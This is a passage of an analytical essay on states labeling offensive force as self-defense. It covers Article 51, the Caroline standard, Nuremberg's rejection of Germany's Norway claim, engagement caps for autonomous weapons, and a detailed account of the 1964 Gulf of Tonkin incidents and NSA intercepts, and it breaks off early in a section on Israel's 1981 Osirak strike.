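# Offensive Force Labeled as Self-Defense, and Defensive Exemptions in Limits on Autonomous Weapons

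## What self-defense permits, and why limits on force exempt it

Since 1945, international law has forbidden states to use force against each other unless the United Nations Security Council authorizes it or they are acting in self-defense. Self-defense is therefore the only ground on which a state may lawfully go to war without permission. Narrower rules tend to make the same exception. Soldiers ordered not to start a fight may shoot back, and a headquarters that insists on approving every strike will usually waive approval for troops under fire. This gives governments and commanders who want to attack a reason to call the attack defense, and some have done so when the facts did not support the claim. The same problem could arise with autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. States that limit what these weapons may do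 on their own will not want the limits to hinder defense.

### The ban and its exception

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter of 1945 bars members from using or threatening force against another state's territory or independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the purposes of the organization. Article 51 makes an exception for the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence", where collective self-defense means aiding another state under attack. The right arises "if an armed attack occurs" against a member and lasts until the Security Council "has taken measures necessary to maintain international peace and security". A state that uses it must immediately report what it has done to the Council.

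These conditions constrain states less than they appear to. The Charter does not define an armed attack, and states have not reliably stopped using force once the Council stepped in. The political scientist Ian Hurd notes in *The permissive power of the ban on war* (2016) that the states claiming self-defense in the wars over Kuwait in 1990 and Afghanistan in 2001 did not defer to the Council, and that the Council then affirmed their right not to.

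The report has some value as evidence, though states often skip it or put little in it. In 1986, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled on US military action against Nicaragua. Just Security's *The United Nations in Hindsight* (2025) recounts that the judges said a missing report may help show whether a state "was itself convinced that it was acting in self-defence".

Most of the dispute is over the word "occurs". Many states, including those in the Non-Aligned Movement, hold that an attack must begin before a state may use force in self-defense. A smaller group, mainly the United States and its allies, also accepts force against an imminent attack, which lawyers call anticipatory self-defense. The two sides were already arguing in the early 1970s, when UN committees tried to define aggression. According to the United Nations' *Article 51*, a digest of those debates,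 some delegates wanted whoever used force first to be presumed guilty. Others replied that the right of self-defense is older than the Charter and does not depend on its wording.

The drafting history does not settle whether the Charter allows self-defense before an attack. Hurd cites Harold Stassen of the US delegation, who said in 1945 that the drafters had deliberately ruled it out. But *Anticipatory Self-Defence in the Legislative History of the United Nations Charter* (1991) ties the phrase to the Act of Chapultepec, a mutual-defense agreement that American states had just concluded. On that account, the drafters wanted to make room for regional pacts, not to confine self-defense to attacks already under way.

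Preventive force is force against a danger that may arise later, when no attack is imminent. It has far fewer defenders than force against an imminent attack, and much of the argument about particular wars is over which of the two they were.

### Necessity, proportionality and the *Caroline*

Even a state that has clearly suffered an armed attack must keep its response "proportional to the armed attack and necessary to respond to it" under customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as binding. The quotation is from the International Court of Justice's Nicaragua judgment, as reproduced in the University of Cambridge's *A Return to the Caroline Correspondence, 1838–1842* (2017).

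Necessity means that nothing short of force would have worked. The United States told the Court that it was defending El Salvador, whose armed opposition had help from Nicaragua. The judges noted that the US measures began months after El Salvador had completely repulsed the opposition's main offensive in January 1981, so the worst of the danger had passed without them. Proportionality limits how much force a state may use. In the 1970s debates, a few delegates opposed any such limit because Article 51 does not mention one. Their opponents warned that defense by wildly disproportionate means "might degenerate into another form of aggression". The Court has since called both conditions settled law.

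For self-defense against attacks that have not yet happened, lawyers cite the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that had been carrying supplies and arms to rebels against the Canadian government. On the night of December 29, 1837, Canadian militia under British authority crossed the Niagara River and set the boat on fire. Probably one American died. In April 1841, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote to the British minister in Washington, Henry Fox, that Britain would have to show a need to defend itself that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain would also have to show that the raiders had done nothing "unreasonable or excessive".

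Webster then applied this standard to the boat. Britain had to show that warning the people on board was impracticable or useless, that the raiders could not have waited for daylight, that they could not have told the innocent from the guilty, and that seizing the vessel would not have been enough. In 1842 a new British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the standard, but the two governments still disagreed about whether the raid had met it.

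In *The Law of the Day*, the Canadian law professor Craig Forcese finds all the modern conditions for self-defense in Webster's phrases. He reads "leaving no choice of means" as necessity, "nothing unreasonable or excessive" as proportionality and "no moment for deliberation" as imminence. But the *Caroline* was a poor example of anticipatory self-defense, because the attack had already begun. By the time of the raid, the rebels had held a piece of Canadian territory for weeks and had shelled the mainland from it. In *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*, a review of Forcese's book on the affair, Waxman (2018) admits to having made the common mistake, in earlier work, of treating the raid as anticipatory.

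Some lawyers think the debate focuses too much on imminence. Thomas Oakley, a retired US military lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026) that Webster's real test was necessity, and that imminence is only one factor in it. Oakley would require a threatened or actual armed attack (or something tantamount to one), the failure or impracticability of alternatives, and competent intelligence that force is needed now. Oakley thinks a "last chance" to act before an adversary's arsenal makes it untouchable could meet the last requirement, even with no attack in prospect. Oakley has a point that imminence can mislead, since a trivial border skirmish may be imminent when a catastrophe is not. But a weapons program that takes years leaves plenty of time for deliberation, and Oakley argues openly for this expansive reading and accepts that it is an argument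 for preventive force.

### Self-defense by a ship or a patrol

The discussion so far concerns government decisions, but military rules also let a commander in the field use force against a hostile act or hostile intent without higher approval. This authority is called unit self-defense. The US military's standing rules of engagement define a hostile act, roughly, as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or others whom those forces have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of them, and under those rules "imminent" does not necessarily mean "immediate."

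Intent is included because a captain who waits for the first missile may lose the ship. But the captain has to infer intent, perhaps from an aircraft's course and speed or from a radar lock, and may have only seconds to do so. States don't report most such decisions to the Security Council. The distinction between unit and national self-defense matters when an incident grows. If a patrol boat fires on a destroyer, the destroyer may fire back in unit self-defense. If the destroyer's government bombs the patrol boat's home port the next day, that is a national decision, and the government must separately show that the bombing was necessary and proportionate.

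### Why a cap on autonomous weapons would need an exemption

Rules for autonomous weapons could acquire the same structure. An engagement cap would limit how many targets such weapons may attack, in total or in a given time, before a person approves more. For example, a battery might be allowed ten targets an hour and then have to hold fire until an officer released it. Caps are appealing partly because software can enforce them without judging whether each target was a proper one, and because they limit the damage a malfunction or a reckless order can do before a person has to review the situation.

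No state has yet adopted a numerical cap on engagements. Treaty proposals include limits on the scale or duration of an attack, but they do not specify a number.

Suppose a navy did adopt a cap of twenty engagements an hour, and one of its ships met a saturation attack, in which so many missiles or drones arrive at once that they overwhelm the defense. Thirty missiles come in low over the water at 300 meters a second. The ship's radar detects them at about 25 kilometers, leaving about 83 seconds before impact. The autonomous defenses stop twenty of them, and then the cap takes effect with ten still on the way.

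An officer could approve more than the cap allows, but a two-second approval that nobody aboard would refuse is a weak check. An enemy who learned or guessed the cap would also know how many missiles to send. Raising the cap to 200 would probably save the ship, but it would also let the same weapons attack 200 targets in an offensive before anyone had to approve more, so no single cap suits both uses.

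Whoever drafts the cap must therefore either include a defensive exemption, which frees defensive fire from the cap, or set a far higher cap for defensive fire. Either way, a person or software must decide which engagements count as defense.

### Mistakes, stretched readings and pretexts

A bad claim of self-defense can be mistaken, expansive, or pretextual. A mistaken claim rests on an honest error of fact, as when a crew fires at a false radar contact that it takes for an attacker. An expansive claim rests on a broad reading of the law, such as the view that a hostile neighbor's weapons program already amounts to an armed attack. Its facts may be accurate, and the people who make it may or may not believe their reading. A claim is pretextual if the people who make it do not believe it, or if defense is not their reason for acting. A mistaken claim becomes pretextual if a government repeats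 it after learning of the error.

Distinguishing an honest mistake from an expansive claim or a pretext requires finding out who knew what, and when. Logs and messages from the time can show that a crew really believed it was under attack, and a government that made an honest mistake has good reason to correct the record once it learns of the error. A fair test of an expansive claim is whether the government would accept the same reading of self-defense from a rival. Signs of pretext include plans that predate the threat they supposedly answer, private doubts about a threat that officials publicly call certain, and staged incidents.

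Nazi Germany's leaders left unusually explicit records of planning pretexts for invasion. According to a United Nations review of the postwar trial at Nuremberg, General Alfred Jodl prepared a memorandum in August 1938, which Hitler approved, on the timing of an invasion of Czechoslovakia and of the "incident" that was to provoke it. A year later, Hitler told his commanders that he would supply a propaganda reason for invading Poland and that it would not matter whether the reason was true. The International Military Tribunal, the court that the Allies set up at Nuremberg, took this account from notes that an Admiral Boehm wrote up on the day of the speech.

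Evidence like that is rare, and the Allies had it only because Germany lost. Outsiders usually have to judge a claim of self-defense by the state's conduct. In 2003 the International Court of Justice ruled on US attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf, which the United States had defended as responses to an attack on one ship and the mining of another. The Court noted that the United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about minelaying and attacks on neutral shipping, but found no evidence that it had ever complained about military activity on the platforms. US forces had also hit one platform as a "target of opportunity", not as a military target chosen in advance. The Court held that the attacks were not necessary. As is typical when a court rejects a claim of self-defense, it did not have to decide whether American officials believed what they said.

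### Who decides: the German claim over Norway

Germany invaded Norway and Denmark on April 9, 1940. At Nuremberg the defense argued that Germany had been forced to attack Norway to forestall an Allied landing. The argument had some basis, since captured documents showed that the Allies had planned to occupy harbors and airports in western Norway. They had agreed on an altered version of the plan on March 20, and a convoy was due to sail in early April.

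The tribunal rejected the argument anyway, largely because of the Germans' own papers. German planning went back to October 1939, well before the Allied plan. The page of the judgment that the history site PHDN reproduces quotes the naval staff's diary for March 23, 1940, which records that a mass British move into Norwegian waters "is not to be expected at the present time". An admiral's entry three days later dismisses the idea of a British landing. Hitler's directive of March 1 did list preventing British encroachment among its aims, together with securing Swedish ore and gaining a better starting line against Britain. But the judges, applying Webster's formula, found that the plans were at most meant to prevent an Allied occupation "at some future date", and that Germany took Norway to get bases. A danger can be real, then, and still not be the reason for the attack. (For Denmark the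 defendants offered no excuse at all.)

They also went further, arguing that Germany alone could judge whether it needed to act and that its judgment was final. They based this on the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states had renounced war as an instrument of policy, and on the reservations that many signatories had made for self-defense. The argument had respectable precedent. The US government had declared in a diplomatic note of June 1928 that the right of self-defense was "inherent in every sovereign state" and that each nation alone was competent to decide when circumstances called for it.

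The tribunal answered that whether an action was aggressive or defensive "must ultimately be subject to investigation and adjudication", since otherwise nobody could enforce international law. Under this rule, a state under attack still makes the first decision itself, because there is no time for anyone else to make it, but its decision is not final. Since then, the United States has often maintained that each state is the sole judge of whether it is acting in self-defense. Linnan (1990), in *Self-Defense, Necessity and U.N. Collective Security*, rejects that position as wrong in law, but accepts the common Anglo-American view that some of the older customary right survives under Article 51.

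### Whether the exception helps or hinders war

Hurd thinks the Charter's ban on force makes some wars easier to choose. Before 1945, governments justified wars in political terms, such as unpaid debts or a dynastic quarrel. The Charter left self-defense as the only lawful motive for a state acting on its own. This made wars of conquest or profit harder to justify, but it also gave legal approval, which governments had not had before, to any war that fits the self-defense label.

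Hurd also traces how states stretched the label, claiming self-defense before an attack and well after one, as when the United States bombed Libya in 1986 about ten days after the bombing of a Berlin disco. States have also claimed it when protecting citizens abroad and when fighting armed groups in distant countries. Because the practice of strong states shapes what the law means, the law shifts toward what they want. Hurd calls the result "infrangible", meaning it cannot be broken, since a state that fights for its own security, as it understands it, automatically complies. A later essay, *If I Had a Rocket Launcher*, uses the example of Central America in the 1980s, where the United States propped up some governments and undermined others, and justified both as self-defense.

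There is a good reply, and Hurd concedes part of it, which is that governments that must give a legal justification find it harder to do things for which none is available. The rest of the reply is that a government claiming self-defense has to assert that an attack happened or was about to happen, and that nothing else would have stopped it. Other people can check those claims. A detailed report to the Security Council gives other states something to answer, as Just Security observes, and their answers become part of the evidence for what the law is. *How Not to Do Things with International Law* (2018), an essay on Hurd's later book, objects that the theory risks endorsing the old realist view of law as power politics in disguise, and that it describes, at best, rule by law.

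But the Council is not a reliable critic. Johnstone argues in *Condoning the Use of Force* that when the Council condones a use of force, it endorses a controversial reading of the law rather than just overlooking one set of facts. That is close to the drift Hurd describes.

Hurd seems right about how governments use the label, and the reply seems right that using it exposes them to contradiction. How much that exposure harms them depends on who can get the facts and how soon. The judges at Nuremberg had the German naval diaries, but only after the war. The judgment on Nicaragua came in 1986, about five years after the US measures began. The first American attack on Iran's oil platforms was in October 1987, and the Court ruled on the attacks in 2003.

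## The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

On August 5, 1964, the United States openly attacked North Vietnam for the first time, bombing naval bases and an oil depot. President Lyndon Johnson presented the bombing as a response to two torpedo attacks on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. The first attack took place on August 2. Reports of a second attack on August 4 prompted the bombing, but that attack never took place. Two days after the bombing, Congress passed a resolution that Johnson used as his legal basis for fighting the Vietnam War.

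### Raids and patrols off the coast

The United States was running two programs off the North Vietnamese coast that summer. *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, Robert Hanyok's history for the National Security Agency (NSA), describes both. One, OPLAN 34A, used fast boats for hit-and-run raids on coastal installations to persuade North Vietnam to stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Americans planned the raids, trained the crews and supplied the equipment, but the crews were South Vietnamese commandos and foreign mercenaries so that Washington could deny involvement. In July, according to an account published by the U.S. Naval Institute, General William Westmoreland, the US commander in South Vietnam, switched the raids from landing commandos to shelling the shore from the boats.

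The other program, the Desoto patrols, sent destroyers along the coast to intercept radio signals and to assert the right to sail in international waters. The destroyers carried their intercept equipment in a van lashed on board. The patrols and the raids had separate commanders, and Hanyok found no operational link between the two programs, but the patrols did collect intelligence for the raiders. In early July Westmoreland asked for more information on the defenses around the islands he planned to attack, and the Navy ordered a new patrol in response. Its purpose, according to the orders sent to American listening posts, was to "stimulate and record" North Vietnamese reactions.

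The destroyer on that patrol was the USS *Maddox*, which had permission to go within eight nautical miles of the coast and four nautical miles of the islands. On the night of July 30–31, South Vietnamese boats shelled the islands of Hon Me and Hon Ngu. The next morning the *Maddox* passed the boats on their way home. The on-scene commander, Captain John Herrick, knew so little about the raids that he mistook them for Soviet-built boats.

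On the morning of August 2, the NSA sent US commands in the region, but not the *Maddox*, a warning that the attacks on Hon Me had put North Vietnam on alert. It said North Vietnam might react to the patrol more severely than the commands would otherwise expect.

### August 2: who fired first

The intercepts from August 2 include both an order to attack and an order not to attack. A North Vietnamese naval base had boats tracking an "enemy" ship, while headquarters in Haiphong told the torpedo boats not to fight by day. The boats attacked despite the recall. Hanyok infers that North Vietnam's navy had lost control of its boats and that Haiphong never wanted a daylight attack.

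At around 2 p.m. the *Maddox* picked up three torpedo boats on radar, turned out to sea and sped up. At 2:40 it radioed that it would fire in self-defense if necessary. At 3:00 Herrick ordered the gun crews to open fire if the boats came within 10,000 yards, or about nine kilometers. Roughly five minutes later the *Maddox* fired three warning rounds, and then it fired at the boats. The boats launched torpedoes, which missed, and hit the ship with one machine-gun bullet. Jets from the carrier *Ticonderoga* arrived and damaged the boats badly, and four sailors died on one of them.

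So the Americans fired first. The Pentagon said in a press release of August 3, reproduced in the Navy Department Library's *Publicly Released Information*, that the *Maddox* opened fire after "three warning shots failed to slow down the attackers". Hanyok is therefore not quite right that the Johnson administration never reported the warning shots. The next evening Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave reporters a chronology that repeats most of the release almost word for word but omits the sentence about warning shots. Johnson had already been told, in a White House memo of August 2 included in the Navy Department Library's *Formerly Classified Documents*, that the captain "returned the fire".

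The *Maddox*'s claim of unit self-defense holds even though it fired first. The ship had intercepted an attack order and was heading away from the coast, and three torpedo boats were chasing it at high speed. Clearer signs of hostile intent would be hard to find. Herrick did leave a generous margin, since North Vietnamese boats normally launched torpedoes from under 1,000 yards, although by the Pentagon's account two of these launched from 5,000. Because the facts supported the claim without any editing, the missing sentence seems to have been dropped to keep the story simple.

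Johnson did not retaliate. The attack had hurt no Americans, and McNamara thought a local commander might have acted on impulse. The United States sent North Vietnam a note warning of "grave consequences" if it attacked again without provocation, and a second destroyer, the USS *Turner Joy*, joined the patrol. On August 3, Johnson announced that US forces would answer any attack on the ships by destroying the attackers, not just driving them off, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

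In a recorded conversation quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's account, McNamara privately told Johnson that the raids on the islands undoubtedly "had bearing on" the attack. He said that the presence of a destroyer in the same area a day later had led the North Vietnamese "to connect the two events".

The raids went on anyway. On the night of August 3–4, South Vietnamese boats fired 770 rounds at a radar site and a security post. North Vietnam protested and wrongly accused the two destroyers of taking part.

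### August 4: firing at phantoms

The second incident began with a misread message. Marines at a listening post in Phu Bai, South Vietnam, intercepted part of an order telling three North Vietnamese boats to get ready for "military operations" that night. The order named no target, but the Marines assumed it meant the destroyers and sent an urgent warning, which reached the *Maddox* at about 6:15 p.m. Herrick did not know that the Marines had guessed the target. He reported that an attack was imminent and moved farther out to sea.

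The night was dark, with thunderstorms and waves of up to six feet. The *Maddox*'s long-range air-search radar and the *Turner Joy*'s fire-control radar were both out of order. Contacts appeared on the screens for a few sweeps, vanished, then turned up somewhere else. At 9:34 the *Maddox* picked up what seemed to be a boat 9,800 yards away, closing at nearly 40 knots. Three minutes later, at 6,200 yards, it appeared to turn sharply. Officers took this for the turn a boat makes after launching a torpedo. Both destroyers opened fire and began to weave.

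The ships' evasive turns led to more false torpedo reports. When a destroyer turned hard, the noise of its propellers bounced off its rudder, and the *Maddox*'s sonar operators mistook the sound for a torpedo. The ships then turned again to avoid it. The operators eventually reported more than twenty torpedoes, while the *Turner Joy*'s sonar detected none all night. Between them the ships fired 249 five-inch and 123 three-inch shells and dropped four or five depth charges. The officer directing the *Maddox*'s main guns never got a lock on anything and concluded that he was aiming at the swells. Commander James Stockdale flew low around the ships for more than 90 minutes and saw "nothing there but black water and American firepower".

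Some people did report seeing something. In 1968 McNamara gave the Senate the names of sailors who described a torpedo wake, a searchlight and the outline of a boat. Four of them, who had never seen a picture of the North Vietnamese type, drew it accurately. This was the best evidence for an attack. But these were people expecting torpedo boats, in the dark, among flares and star shells, and the pilots who could see the destroyers' wakes from 2,000 to 3,000 yards mostly saw no others. (Two did report gun flashes and a "snakey" wake.)

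Herrick had doubts within an hour of the last shot. He cabled that many of the contacts and torpedoes "appear doubtful", blamed freak weather effects on radar and "overeager sonarmen", and suggested a complete evaluation before anyone took further action. He also asked for a daylight search for wreckage. But in a later message he said he was certain that the original ambush had been real, though he could not say how many boats had taken part.

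### How the doubts ended in Washington

Within three hours of the end of the shooting, Johnson had approved an air strike on North Vietnamese bases. Herrick's message made McNamara hesitate. Just after 4 p.m. in Washington, he asked Admiral Ulysses Sharp in Hawaii whether there might have been no attack. Sharp said there was a "slight possibility" of that and advised waiting for definite information. McNamara agreed to hold the order while the carriers got ready.

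By then the NSA had issued a translation of an intercepted North Vietnamese message. In what seemed to be a report on the battle, the North Vietnamese claimed to have shot down two American planes and admitted losing two ships. At 5:23 Sharp told the director of the Joint Staff that the message "pins it down better than anything so far". McNamara was also satisfied, and the order went out at about 6:30.

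McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff relied on five pieces of evidence. Two were sightings from the destroyers, one of a searchlight with automatic-weapons fire and one of lights on a boat's bridge. The other three depended on a single NSA translation of an intercepted message. Two were claims in that message, that a North Vietnamese boat had fired on American planes and that two boats had been lost. The third was Sharp's own conclusion, which the translation had helped him reach.

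Carrier planes flew 64 sorties against four patrol-boat bases and the oil depot at Vinh, which held a tenth of North Vietnam's petroleum storage. By the Pentagon's count, they damaged or destroyed about 25 boats. North Vietnam shot down two planes, killing one pilot and capturing the other.

In a televised address reproduced in The History Place's *Vietnam War*, Johnson called the response "limited and fitting". McNamara announced it as "retaliation for this unprovoked aggression". The word "retaliation" was awkward because the UN Charter makes no exception for punishing an attack. The destroyers' crews could claim unit self-defense on the night of August 4 even if they were wrong about the boats, but that claim did not cover bombing the bases half a day later. By the American account, the attackers had already gone and had not damaged either ship. The government could have argued that two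 attacks in three days made a third likely, but only if the second attack had really happened.

### The claim at the United Nations

The same afternoon, the US ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, took the case to the Security Council. The UN Security Council's *Eleven Hundred and Fortieth Meeting* (1964) records that he spoke of two "armed attacks on the high seas" and invoked the duty to report self-defense measures at once. He was presenting as self-defense what McNamara had called retaliation in Washington.

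The Soviet delegate, Platon Morozov, asked for a day's delay to get instructions and to let the Council study the question "from all sides". Jiří Hájek of Czechoslovakia objected that members had only the American version. He added that he could have understood the hurry if the United States had come to the Council before the bombing. The British delegate replied that Stevenson was only making the report the Charter required. The United States did report promptly, but the other members had no way to check its account.

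North Vietnam did not appear before the UN Security Council. Cleveland, a State Department official, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that even the Soviets were unsure whether it would accept an invitation. North Vietnam gave its side in a statement that the Soviet Union circulated as the Council's *Letter Dated 12 August 1964* (1964), which calls the American action a "premeditated war act".

In his speech, excerpted in *UN Ambassador Adlai Stevenson on the Gulf of Tonkin Incident* (1964), Stevenson argued that the attacks "make no sense whatsoever standing alone" and had to be part of a larger communist plan. The raids were a simpler explanation, and Johnson had already heard it from the director of the CIA, John McCone. When Johnson asked his advisers on August 4 whether North Vietnam wanted a war, McCone answered that the North Vietnamese were "reacting defensively to our attacks on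 their offshore islands".

### The resolution in Congress

On August 5 Johnson asked Congress for a resolution of support, citing "further deliberate attacks" (Johnson, 1964, *The Tonkin Gulf Incident*). Congress passed it on August 7 by 416 votes to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. The preamble, reproduced in Alpha History's *The US Congress' Gulf of Tonkin Resolution (1964)*, declares that North Vietnam had "deliberately and repeatedly attacked" American ships, but "repeatedly" was true only if the August 4 attack had happened.

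The resolution backed the president in taking "all necessary measures to repel any armed attack" on US forces and "to prevent further aggression". The first phrase describes self-defense, but the second is much broader because it does not specify who the aggressor is, where the aggression occurs, or how imminent it must be. Johnson understood this breadth, and joked that the resolution was like Grandma's nightshirt because "it covers everything".

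President Johnson's officials had wanted a congressional resolution on the use of force for months. In June, William Bundy of the State Department had drafted one that would have let the president decide how serious a communist threat was and what force to use against it. Johnson had shelved it because he feared it would spoil his moderate image before the November election.

McNamara's testimony helped the resolution pass. When Senator Wayne Morse asked on August 6 whether the raids had provoked North Vietnam, McNamara answered that the Navy had played no part in any South Vietnamese actions and had not known of them, "if there were any". At a news conference later that day, he denied knowing of any clashes between the two Vietnamese navies. The U.S. Naval Institute's account calls this a lie and accuses him of deliberately misleading Congress. McNamara told the Senate in 1968 that he had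 informed committee members about the raids at a private meeting on August 3, and that he had said only that the destroyers had no part in them. That may clear him of hiding the raids from those senators, but it does not explain what he said at the news conference or why he kept using the word "unprovoked".

### Hanyok's study of the intercepts

For decades the debate over August 4 was mostly about radar, sonar and witnesses, because the intercepts were secret. Hanyok's study appeared in a classified NSA journal in 2001. According to the National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005), the researcher Matthew Aid requested the study in 2004, learned that senior officials were trying to block its release, and went to the *New York Times*, which reported that the officials feared comparisons with the faulty intelligence behind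 the Iraq war. The NSA released the study in late 2005.

Hanyok worked from 122 relevant intelligence reports, while the NSA's official version had used fifteen. He checked the Phu Bai warning first. The boats it named included a torpedo boat damaged on August 2, and the Vietnamese phrase for "military operations" can also mean a movement or voyage. San Miguel, a Navy listening post in the Philippines, had translated the same message as an instruction about refueling. At almost the same time as the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai itself reported that two damaged torpedo boats were about to be towed, and North Vietnam's navy spent the night on salvage work.

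No other boats match the reported events. Patrol boats from the base the NSA suggested would have had to cover about 180 nautical miles in under two and a half hours to reach the place where the *Maddox* detected them. That would have required a speed of more than 70 knots, and their top speed was 44.

Hanyok also looked for the signals that an attack should have produced. On August 2 the Americans had intercepted attack orders, tracking reports and a good deal of confusion. On August 4 they intercepted none of these, and no signals from the boats' radars. The last accurate North Vietnamese fix on the destroyers was hours old. A North Vietnamese naval station's August 6 summary of the recent fighting described August 2 and August 5 but did not mention August 4.

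The message that had convinced McNamara and Sharp had a North Vietnamese time stamp barely an hour after the destroyers opened fire, too early for a report on a battle that lasted about two hours. Hanyok found that the NSA had combined two separate messages. The first probably referred to August 2. In San Miguel's version, it reported the loss of "two comrades"; the NSA's version changed this to two ships. The second described aircraft falling into the sea and was probably about the American flares. The original Vietnamese text, which could settle the wording, is missing from the NSA's files.

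The misreadings could all have been honest. According to one linguist, the analysts were unsure which day the message was about and chose August 4 because of when they had intercepted it, which Hanyok calls an analytic "coin toss". The NSA's conduct in the following weeks is harder to excuse. An August 6 summary stated that the intercepts showed "irrefutably" that North Vietnam had planned and fought the battle. Part of its evidence was a line saying that a commander "had met the enemy", but the original message was an instruction about what to do *when* the boats met the enemy, sent after the supposed battle was over. In October the agency compiled a chronology using only six of the 59 reports bearing on August 4, the only six that could suggest an attack. It later used this chronology as its source for answering Congress.

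Hanyok concludes that people at the NSA made "an active effort to make SIGINT [signals intelligence] fit the claim". He does not allege a conspiracy or forged intercepts, and he rejects the idea that the White House pressed the agency for a particular answer. He thinks the staff believed the Navy and explained away the contrary evidence. The U.S. Naval Institute's account overstates his findings when it reports that he concluded some intercepts were falsified.

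### The rebuttal and the reply

Louis Giles, the NSA's director of policy and records, responded in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that there had been no attack, though he thought the intercepts alone could not prove this. He denied that the agency had skewed or withheld anything. He said it had sent its reports to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and others as they came in, and one manager recalled that officials "downtown" wanted all the material so that they could do their own analysis. Giles described the October chronology as an internal history with very few readers. He pointed out that the confusion between "comrades" and "boats" had reached Johnson himself, which would be unlikely if the agency were hiding its doubts. He suggested that the missing text might have been discarded in a routine clear-out, and quoted McNamara as saying that the intercepts were "not the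 deciding factor".

Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, rebutted several of these points. The phrase about the deciding factor came from a friendly senator, Stuart Symington, and McNamara only agreed with it. Moments earlier, McNamara had called the intercepts "one of the major factors". A military study begun in 1965 also showed that McNamara and Sharp were holding the strike until the NSA's translation arrived. The missing papers were finished reports and their attachments, not the raw intercepts that the agency routinely destroyed. As for the chronology, an August 1964 memo described a joint review for the directors of the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

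According to Hanyok, an expert told Johnson that the word translated as "comrades" could mean either men or boats. The Vietnamese word does not have both meanings, so the expert had wrongly attributed a contradiction between two translations to an ambiguity in the original.

Giles is right that individual reports casting doubt on the attack circulated. San Miguel's "comrades" version was among Sharp's reasons for doubt that afternoon, and Hanyok concedes in a note that a Pentagon chronology of August 10 put "(possibly two boats)" beside "two comrades". Many of the other translations did not exist until days after the strike, so nobody could have withheld them from Johnson on August 4. Hanyok's charge does hold for the summaries and the chronology. These mattered more than Giles allows, because officials in a hurry read the summary, and only an agency with all the reports can assess them as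 a whole.

### A mistake that became useful

Nobody staged the events of August 4. Two crews fired hundreds of shells at what they took for enemies, and their commander reported his doubts within the hour. McNamara rightly asked whether there had been an attack and held the strike until he thought he had an answer. At that point the claim of an attack was an honest mistake, though a hasty one. It got less scrutiny than it needed because it suited people who had already drafted a resolution and listed 98 bombing targets in North Vietnam.

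A similar scare the next month shows how more scrutiny could prevent a strike. On September 18, two other destroyers on a Desoto patrol fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five. The military again prepared a strike, but the Joint Chiefs ordered a search for debris the next morning. The search found nothing, not even an oil slick, and Johnson dropped the matter. Herrick had asked for the same kind of search on August 4, but Washington did not wait for it. The September decision is some evidence against the theory that Johnson would take any excuse to bomb, though by then he already had the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution and may have had less need for an excuse.

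Whether the mistake became a pretext depends on what Johnson and McNamara each came to believe. A few days after the resolution passed, Johnson reportedly said that "those damn, stupid sailors were just shooting at flying fish". If he meant it, he knew the claim was doubtful and let it stand. McNamara told the Senate in 1968 that the evidence was "incontrovertible" and still found it convincing in his 1995 memoir, so he may have sincerely believed that the second attack happened. He has less excuse for the word "unprovoked", because he had told Johnson at the time that the raids had a bearing on the first attack.

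The patrol itself was probably lawful. The United States recognized territorial waters of three miles, and according to McNamara North Vietnam did not claim twelve until that September. But a lawful patrol can still be intended partly to see how the other side reacts. Hanyok thinks Washington simply failed to imagine that North Vietnam would connect the destroyers with the raids. That is believable for August 2, but by August 3 McNamara had made the connection himself, Herrick had warned that North Vietnam "considers itself at war with us", and the ships went back the same day that another raid set out.

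The crews still had the right to shoot back, but these facts weakened the U.S. government's case for bombing, because a state that can stop an attack by moving a ship or calling off a raid still has alternatives to force. North Vietnam also had a claim to self-defense, since boats that Americans had supplied and sent were shelling its islands. McNamara answered that the raids were themselves defensive, a response to some 1,400 infiltrators whom North Vietnam had landed by sea in the second half of 1961. Each side could call its latest action defensive by pointing to an earlier action by the other.

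Outsiders could not test the American version of events because the United States held nearly all the evidence for it. McNamara told the Senate in 1968 that the intelligence was "unimpeachable", and the senators who doubted him could rely only on the NSA's chronology. In 1972 Louis Tordella, then the agency's second-in-command, conceded to a Senate aide that the crucial intercept might refer to August 2. The public did not see most of the remaining evidence until 2005, and the Vietnamese text of that intercept was still missing when Hanyok wrote his reply in 2006.

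## Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor, 1981, and the meaning of "imminent"

When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor on June 7, 1981, it argued that the strike was self-defense because Iraq was acquiring the means to destroy Israel. Unlike President Johnson, who justified bombing North Vietnam with an attack that had not taken place, Israel did not claim that Iraq had just attacked it or was about to. No member of the UN Security Council accepted Israel's argument, but members gave different reasons. Those differences still matter because governments have since stretched the word "imminent" to cover cases much like this one.

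### The raid and Israel's case

French engineers were building the Osirak reactor at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad. Ruys (2018), in *Israel's Airstrike Against Iraq's Osiraq Nuclear Reactor*, writes that eight F-16s and six F-15s took part in the raid, and that the two-minute bombing effectively destroyed the $275 million reactor and killed four people, including a French technician. Israel reported the raid to the Security Council the next day.

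Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, set out the legal case on June 12, in the UN Security Council's *2280th Meeting* (1981). He said Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948 and rejected any negotiated peace. It had plenty of oil, yet it had ordered a powerful research reactor that ran on weapons-grade uranium, and it had turned down a less enriched fuel. Blum described two routes to a bomb. Iraq could divert the fuel, of which its supplier had promised about 80 kilograms, enough for three or four bombs. Or it could make plutonium by surrounding the reactor core with natural uranium, and extract enough for about one bomb a year. By Israel's estimate, Iraq could have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1980s.

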